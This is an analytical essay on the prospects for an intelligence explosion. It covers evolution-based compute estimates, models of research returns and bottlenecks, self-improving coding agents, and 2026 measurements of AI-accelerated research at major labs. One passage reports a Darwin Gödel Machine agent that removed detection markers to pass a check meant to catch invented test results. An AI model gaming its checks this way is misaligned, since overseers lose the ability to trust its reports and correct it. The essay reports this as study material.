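Hard steps should also be scattered fairly evenly through the planet's history, even if some are much harder than others. The six million years since our common ancestor with chimpanzees make up only about 0.13% of that history, so they are unlikely to contain several hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that they contain at most one. The model still allows for one, because the arrival of human intelligence might be the last hard step.

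The hominid argument therefore holds up better under this test than the broader claim that intelligence is easy to evolve from scratch. But the test concerns only how much luck evolution needed, so even if the path had no hard steps, engineers' progress along it could still be long and gradual.

### The cost of running evolution again

If evolution could find human intelligence, a computer could in principle repeat the search. Cotra estimated the cost by adding up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since neurons first appeared, about 600 million years ago. That is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, and she put the total at about 10²⁵ FLOPs per second:

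10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOPs

The developers of the strongest models do not publish how much computation they use to train them. One of the largest public estimates, by the research group Epoch AI, is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. Running evolution again would take 200 trillion times as much. Even if a training run in 2026 was 20 times as large as Grok 4's, evolution would still take 10 trillion times as much computation as that run. At 10¹² FLOPs per joule, roughly the efficiency of a modern GPU, rerunning evolution would use more than 100 million times as much energy as the world consumes in a year.

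Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation for simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with 10²⁵ neurons. They give a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPs per second, depending on how much detail the simulation of each neuron needs. The low end seems to be a mistake, because the simplest neurons they consider need about 1 FLOP per second each, so their own figures give 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOPs per second. Over a year, that comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOPs, close to Cotra's figure. *How many neurons are there?* (2018) puts the number of neurons on Earth at only 10²³ to 10²⁴, which would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

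Other corrections raise the amount of computation needed. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2024) collects criticisms of Cotra's estimate, which leaves out the world the animals live in. Depending on the detail required, simulating that world might add almost nothing, or it might raise the total to 10⁶⁰ FLOPs if every molecule on Earth mattered. If evolution on Earth needed unusual luck, a computer might also have to repeat the search many times, and one of the criticisms allows for up to a millionfold increase for this.

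The table compares several ways of estimating the computation needed. The third and fourth rows are rough calculations from figures in Cotra's report and in Shulman and Bostrom's paper.

| What the estimate covers | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Searching for a genome, with one five-year trial for each of its 750 million bytes | 10³³ |
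| Repeating only the human line since its split from chimpanzees | 2 × 10³⁶ |
| All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ |

The first figure assumes that a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* attributes the gap between the top and bottom rows to a disagreement about whether intelligence comes mostly from learning during a lifetime or from evolution, which found the brain's initial structure and its way of learning.

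Cotra doubted that the lifetime figure was the right guide, and when she used it, she multiplied it by about a thousand, to 10²⁷ FLOPs. Byrnes's forecast is far below even the unadjusted figure of about 10²⁴ FLOPs for a single brain. The largest language models of 2022 took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, and he forecast a thousandth of that, which is about 1/400 of Cotra's unadjusted figure.

### Shortcuts through evolution

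Most of evolution's work had nothing to do with intelligence. It produced immune systems and better digestion, and it kept repeating mutations that were always fatal. An engineer could skip all this and select directly for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom don't know how much computation this would save, but suggest it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Applied to Cotra's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOPs, those savings would leave 10³⁶, 10³¹ or 10¹⁶. The first is billions of times larger than any known training run, while a gaming GPU could finish the last in a couple of minutes. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to how much computation an efficient search would need.

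Starting the simulation later, with a chimpanzee-like brain, would still take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom put the human population before farming at under 10 million. Simulating 10 million modern brains for six million years would take about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOPs, or four billion times the computation used to train Grok 4. This figure is too high for the earlier part of the period, when brains were smaller, but correcting for that would hardly change the result. It also leaves out the computation needed to find a chimpanzee-like brain.

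A search could also get more information from each trial. An animal's life gives evolution little more than a count of its offspring, whereas gradient descent calculates how every weight in a network should change. A compact genome of the kind Zador recommends would leave fewer numbers to find, which is the idea behind the third row of the table. In 2020, Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a genome soon, because they would need to understand much better how the brain develops.

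The most successful shortcut has been to copy what evolution and culture have already produced. Language models learn from human writing, so they don't have to rediscover language, arithmetic or physics. This is why they could reach expert level in mathematics with far less than 10⁴¹ FLOPs. Their success is therefore little evidence about whether an open-ended search starting from nothing could do the same.

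### Does a brain have to grow?

Peter Robin Hiesinger, a neurobiologist in Berlin, argues in *The Self-Assembling Brain* (2021) that one of these shortcuts, reading the brain's wiring from the genome without letting the brain grow, is impossible. In his account, the genome starts a process in which each step creates the conditions for the next. It contains no description of the wiring, even in compressed form, and the information in the finished brain appears only as that process uses time and energy.

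Hiesinger illustrates this with Rule 110, a cellular automaton that consists of a single row of cells. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. A cell becomes 0 if all three are 1, if all three are 0, or if only the left neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 1. A row with a single 1 develops like this, leaving out the zeros on either side:

1 → 11 → 111 → 1101 → 11111 → 110001

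The rule fits into eight bits, yet it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. So no general formula can predict what every starting row will eventually do, and in many cases the only known way to find out is to run the steps. Hiesinger thinks the same is true of brains, and that an artificial system with human-like intelligence would also have to grow and learn over time. If he is right, nobody could know how a mutation affects intelligence until the resulting brain had developed, which would make a sudden jump through redesign much less likely.

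The argument convincingly explains why growth is hard to predict, but a structure that has grown once can be reproduced without repeating the growth. Anyone can write down 110001 without running Rule 110, and a developer can copy a trained network without training it again. An engineer also doesn't need to reproduce a particular human brain, since any network with the same abilities would do.

Trained networks are the clearest evidence that a network can become capable without growing. Language models have all their units and permitted connections from the start, yet they reach expert level in many subjects. In experiments by Nisioti and colleagues, growing a network had no measurable advantage over setting all its weights in one step.

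Part of Hiesinger's point applies to these networks. Training also takes a long time and uses a great deal of energy, and developers can't know exactly what a network will be able to do until they have trained it. His stronger claim is about human-like intelligence, and current models are not a full test of it because they need so much more data than a child. Growth may give the brain part of its head start in learning. To find out, researchers would have to grow networks and see whether they learn from much less data than ordinary ones of the same size, but the networks grown so far have been too small.

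## Would a system that improves its own design speed up or slow down?

Better brains never made natural selection better at designing brains. An AI system that designs AI systems might be different, because each improvement could also help with the next. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that this would lead to runaway progress, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966).

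Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

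The argument leaves out how hard each improvement would be. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 and its successors have 110, 115, 117.5 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. An explosion requires the machines' skill to grow faster than the difficulty of improving them.

### A model with one number

A simple model makes this condition precise. Let A be the quality of the system's design and R the total amount of research done so far:

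A = R^r, and research proceeds at rate A

The number r measures how well research pays off. Doubling A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the system now does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

times as long as the last.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
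|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 3.3 years |

When r is 0.5, the system keeps improving forever, by the same amount each year. When r is 1, it grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. When r is 2, the doublings come so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 3.4 years. No real system can become infinitely good, so r would have to fall at some point, but the model can't predict when.

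It also leaves out most of what AI research needs, including people, computer chips, training data, and time to train and test each new system. And it assumes that a design twice as good does research twice as fast, but a network that predicts text twice as efficiently might be no better at choosing experiments.

### What past research suggests about r

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of research effort with the improvement in algorithms. If total research doubles twice while efficiency doubles three times, r is 1.5. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI research, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r is 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 0.89 times as long as the last, and if r is 1.9, it would take 0.72 times as long. A thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings,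 would take 6.3 times as long as the first doubling if r is 1.2 and 3.4 times as long if r is 1.9.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, also conclude that the returns to research may be high enough for a runaway loop, even without more chips. In the companion paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden let r start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 and fall as software approached its limits. That starting range for r includes both a sharp slowdown and an explosion, which shows how little the data constrain it. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Both figures assume that AI has already taken over all of AI research.

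The historical estimates may also be too high. Much of the past gain in efficiency came from the transformer, whose advantage grew as developers used more computation. Attributing the whole gain to research therefore counts some of the effect of larger computers as research progress. If half of the measured improvement came from added computation, an r of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and each doubling would take 26% longer than the last.

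### Experiments that cleverness cannot replace

Even a brilliant researcher in AI has to run experiments, which need computing power. If the number of researchers grew a thousandfold overnight, they would have to share the same chips.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. In a standard economic formula,

research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

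L is the amount of thinking and C is the amount of computation for experiments. The formula gives each a weight of one half to keep the example simple. Suppose L rises from 1 to 1,000 while C stays at 1. If σ is 2, output rises 266-fold. If σ is 0.5, output doesn't quite double. As σ approaches 0, the gain from the extra thinking approaches 0 too.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made a first attempt to estimate σ for leading AI companies, using two models. In the baseline model, thinking could easily replace computation. The other model accounted for the growing amount of computation needed for experiments at the scale of the largest current systems, and it gave a σ close to 0, meaning that thinking could hardly replace computation.

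The models differ in what they count as an experiment. If a company has ten times as much computation per researcher as before, each researcher can run far more experiments of the same size. But if a full-scale experiment also needs ten times as much computation, each researcher can run only as many full-scale experiments as before. Which model applies depends on whether discoveries need full-scale tests. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on wages and research computing, so their estimates can't be used to tell which model applies.

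Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If an algorithm halves the computation needed to train a network, researchers can run twice as many tests. A second obstacle is that training a new system from scratch takes months, but Eth and Davidson argue that more efficient training could shorten this. Researchers can also improve an existing network instead of starting again.

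Another way to save computation is to simulate the research itself. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* describes Dream-RSI, a Google DeepMind system that builds simulators from the records of earlier searches. It can then try thousands of search strategies without repeating the compute-heavy experiments. But the simulators may be unreliable for ideas unlike any in those records.

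Small experiments have a similar weakness, since they would have missed most of the transformer's advantage. The compute objection is therefore strongest for new architectures and weakest for changes that work the same way at any size, such as faster code.

Bottlenecks can also weaken the loop without stopping it. In the simple model, doubling A doubled the speed of research. If doubling A instead multiplies the speed by only 2^s, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last. With r at 1.5, this factor is 0.79 when s is 1, so progress speeds up. When s is 0.5, the factor is 1.12, so progress slows down even though the returns to research haven't changed.

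*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms lead directly to further algorithmic improvements. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does better research. Shortages of human labour or computation for experiments weaken the second loop.

The labour shortage would come from tasks that only people can do. If these tasks take 5% of a research project's time, even infinitely fast AI can make the project at most 20 times faster, a limit known as Amdahl's law. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) ignores shortages of computation for experiments and lets the human-only share shrink as AI improves. If the share fell from 5% to 1%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 20 to 100 times. The outcome therefore depends partly on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks, and *What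 if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds indirect evidence that sufficiently rapid automation could overcome the labour shortage.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, rejected Good's argument in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He has two main objections.

Chollet's first argument is that a mind's abilities depend on its body, its surroundings and its civilisation's tools and knowledge as well as its brain, so improving the brain alone would soon stop helping. For example, people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things. In his view, no individual human has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation might do so gradually, with many contributors.

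Chollet's second objection is that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science produces better instruments, computers and methods of communication, which help scientists, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet he estimates that important discoveries have arrived at a roughly steady rate, which he attributes to each field getting harder and researchers spending more time on training and coordination. In the model, this would put r for science as a whole far below 1.

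The comparison with science is imperfect, because discoveries in physics don't make physicists' brains faster or let anyone copy the best physicist. AI research could do both for AI systems that do research. The rate of progress also depends on how it is measured. Important discoveries may come at a steady rate, but the computation needed to train a language model to a given level has fallen exponentially.

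The first objection looks weaker than it did in 2017. Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to produce their computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Claude relied on the accumulated knowledge of civilisation, as Chollet would expect, but that knowledge was already available to it. His argument still applies where a result depends on slow physical experiments.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

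Experiments in self-improvement have so far tested only parts of the loop. In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for most useful programs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a project that Clune helped lead, replaces the proof with a test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the ordinary program code that gives it tools and instructions. The system repeats these steps:

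1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions.
2. That agent studies its failures and writes a change to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent still works and can edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made of real faults in software projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had improved their own tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun making several attempts at a problem and choosing the best.

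Two controls tested which parts of the system mattered. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so later agents could get better at programming but never did the redesigning. In the other, the system kept only the latest agent instead of an archive. Both did worse than the full DGM. The first result is more relevant to Good's argument because it suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at improving agents.

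But the agents rewrote only the code around the language model, and the model's weights and wiring never changed. The search procedure also stayed fixed, including the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. This limited how far the loop could improve the system, because better tools can only bring out abilities that the model already has. New models have made a larger difference. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, language models went from solving a few per cent of SWE-bench to nearly all of it in two years.

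The DGM also showed how a self-improving system can get around its designers' checks. The researchers wanted an agent to stop inventing results for tests it had never run, and they used markers in its records to detect invented results. One version scored perfectly by removing the markers.

Several successors have extended the loop:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). A mediocre agent can therefore survive if it tends to produce good ones.
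- Live-SWE-Agent, which the same survey describes, changes its own tools while it is working on a problem.
- Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the changes, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports brought gains across different subjects.
- A-Evolve-Training changes a network's weights. It tested different ways of training a language model with 30 billion weights and used the results to plan further tests. Over four rounds, the model improved modestly, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*

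None of these experiments has shown improvements arriving faster and faster over many rounds. ASI-ARCH steadily produced new designs, but it didn't show this either, because the language models that wrote the designs stayed the same.

AlphaEvolve comes closer to a complete loop, because it runs on Gemini and has helped to train Gemini, but its effect on training was very small. If a 23% speed-up of one operation shortened training by only 1%, that operation took up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms halve the computation needed every eight months. At that rate, they would normally save another 1% in about three and a half days.

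### Anthropic's figures

By 2026, language models were doing enough research inside the leading companies that their effect on the pace of progress could be measured. Anthropic reports that by May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, although Anthropic thinks this overstates the real gain in productivity.

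Claude is strongest when somebody else sets the goal. In one test, it has to speed up code that trains a small network. The average speed-up rose from threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

In another experiment, Claude-powered agents investigated how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it, working for a total of 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computation. People had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

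Judging what to do next is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen badly, and asked its models to suggest a next step using only the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% result shows that Claude can catch some mistakes, but not that it has better judgement than the researchers.

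Anthropic also measures the share of its AI research that Claude leads. Claude counts as leading a task if it can do most of it from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that this share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude did not yet work fully on its own in any of the areas measured. The measure covers about 15,000 tasks sampled from the company's internal records, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how people and AI had carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, so Anthropic's model graded its own contribution.

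The share of tasks that AI leads doesn't measure speed either. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure speed directly by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In results published on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace had risen 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

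METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and none of it to faster growth in training computation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the 80% figure is very uncertain. People still directed the work, and AI mostly assisted them.

Employees' own estimates were much higher. In informal polls, they said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were right, Amdahl's law could explain the difference. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process takes

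0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.5

of the original time, which is a twofold speed-up. Anthropic has already met one such limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

METR's estimate is the best public evidence of a speed-up, but it has important weaknesses. The index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the general improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing what drives the speed-up could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Without the removed evidence, outsiders can't tell whether any of the speed-up came from new architectures.

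A doubling of the pace could be the start of an accelerating loop, in which better models keep raising the pace, or a single gain from adopting AI assistants, after which progress would continue at twice the old rate. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

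### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. The company's internal index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant, according to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. Agents handled 11.9% of code changes almost entirely by themselves in September, up from 7.5% in April, and the rest needed human help. The assessment also relied on a survey of only 12 senior staff.

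The disagreement with METR is smaller than it seems. Google's figures amount to a pace about 1.3 times the earlier one, which is at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. A test that finds no significant difference may have had too few months of data to detect one. The companies also use different indexes and may use AI differently, so their speed-ups could differ.

In late November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement were driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He gave no measurement of the effect. He also credited decisions and investments made six or seven months earlier and insisted that there had been no sudden change, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. Three more Gemini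 4 models had followed Argon by then, so the situation may have changed since October. Without new figures, though, the October report is the better evidence.

OpenAI's data show rapid growth in the use of agents. In September, its research organisation recorded 3.1 days of agents' work for every eight hours of human work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). A day of an agent's work is worth less than a day of a researcher's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October agents could complete 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that take four to eight hours. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

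OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. But OpenAI didn't ask whether agents could make up for a severe shortage of computing power, and it expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

### Forecasts and doubts

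Forecasters have moved their dates for automated coding earlier. The AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder. A company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

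The group went much further in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They all now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Before this update, the earliest of their forecasts had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

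Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. The forecast assumes that this acceleration continues, so it does not independently support the laboratories' figures. Some experts had underestimated the change. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

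Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea of AI producing better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He told Live Science that evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning have improved themselves in limited ways for decades. A system that kept improving would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and test the results thoroughly in the real world. This is a good argument against a system improving itself entirely inside one computer, but it is less persuasive when the process includes people, chip factories and data centres, as it does at AI companies now.

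John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Mint that people have for years used each generation of models to help write the code for the next. Earlier attempts to have AI improve AI brought only small gains.

A team at Princeton University and its partners ran the most direct test of the remaining human advantage. They gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars' worth of computation, and six days to work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the original authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers.

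The agents proposed some impressive directions, then abandoned them on the basis of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. Both stopped with more than half of their AI model budget unspent. Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred the approach they would have taken themselves. Still, the failures resemble those of the agent that spent ten weeks on an image network and kept proposing small variations.

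Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who write AI as Normal Technology, developed the point with Rishi Bommasani in a November essay, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and argue that the pace of human and organisational change will shape AI's effects more than its capabilities will. The second claim is about society as a whole, where laws and habits change slowly. An AI company can reorganise its research much faster, so the gap in open-ended work is the more serious obstacle to a self-improving system. The automated searches described earlier all worked to raise a given score, and people still do most of the work of choosing which scores are worth raising.
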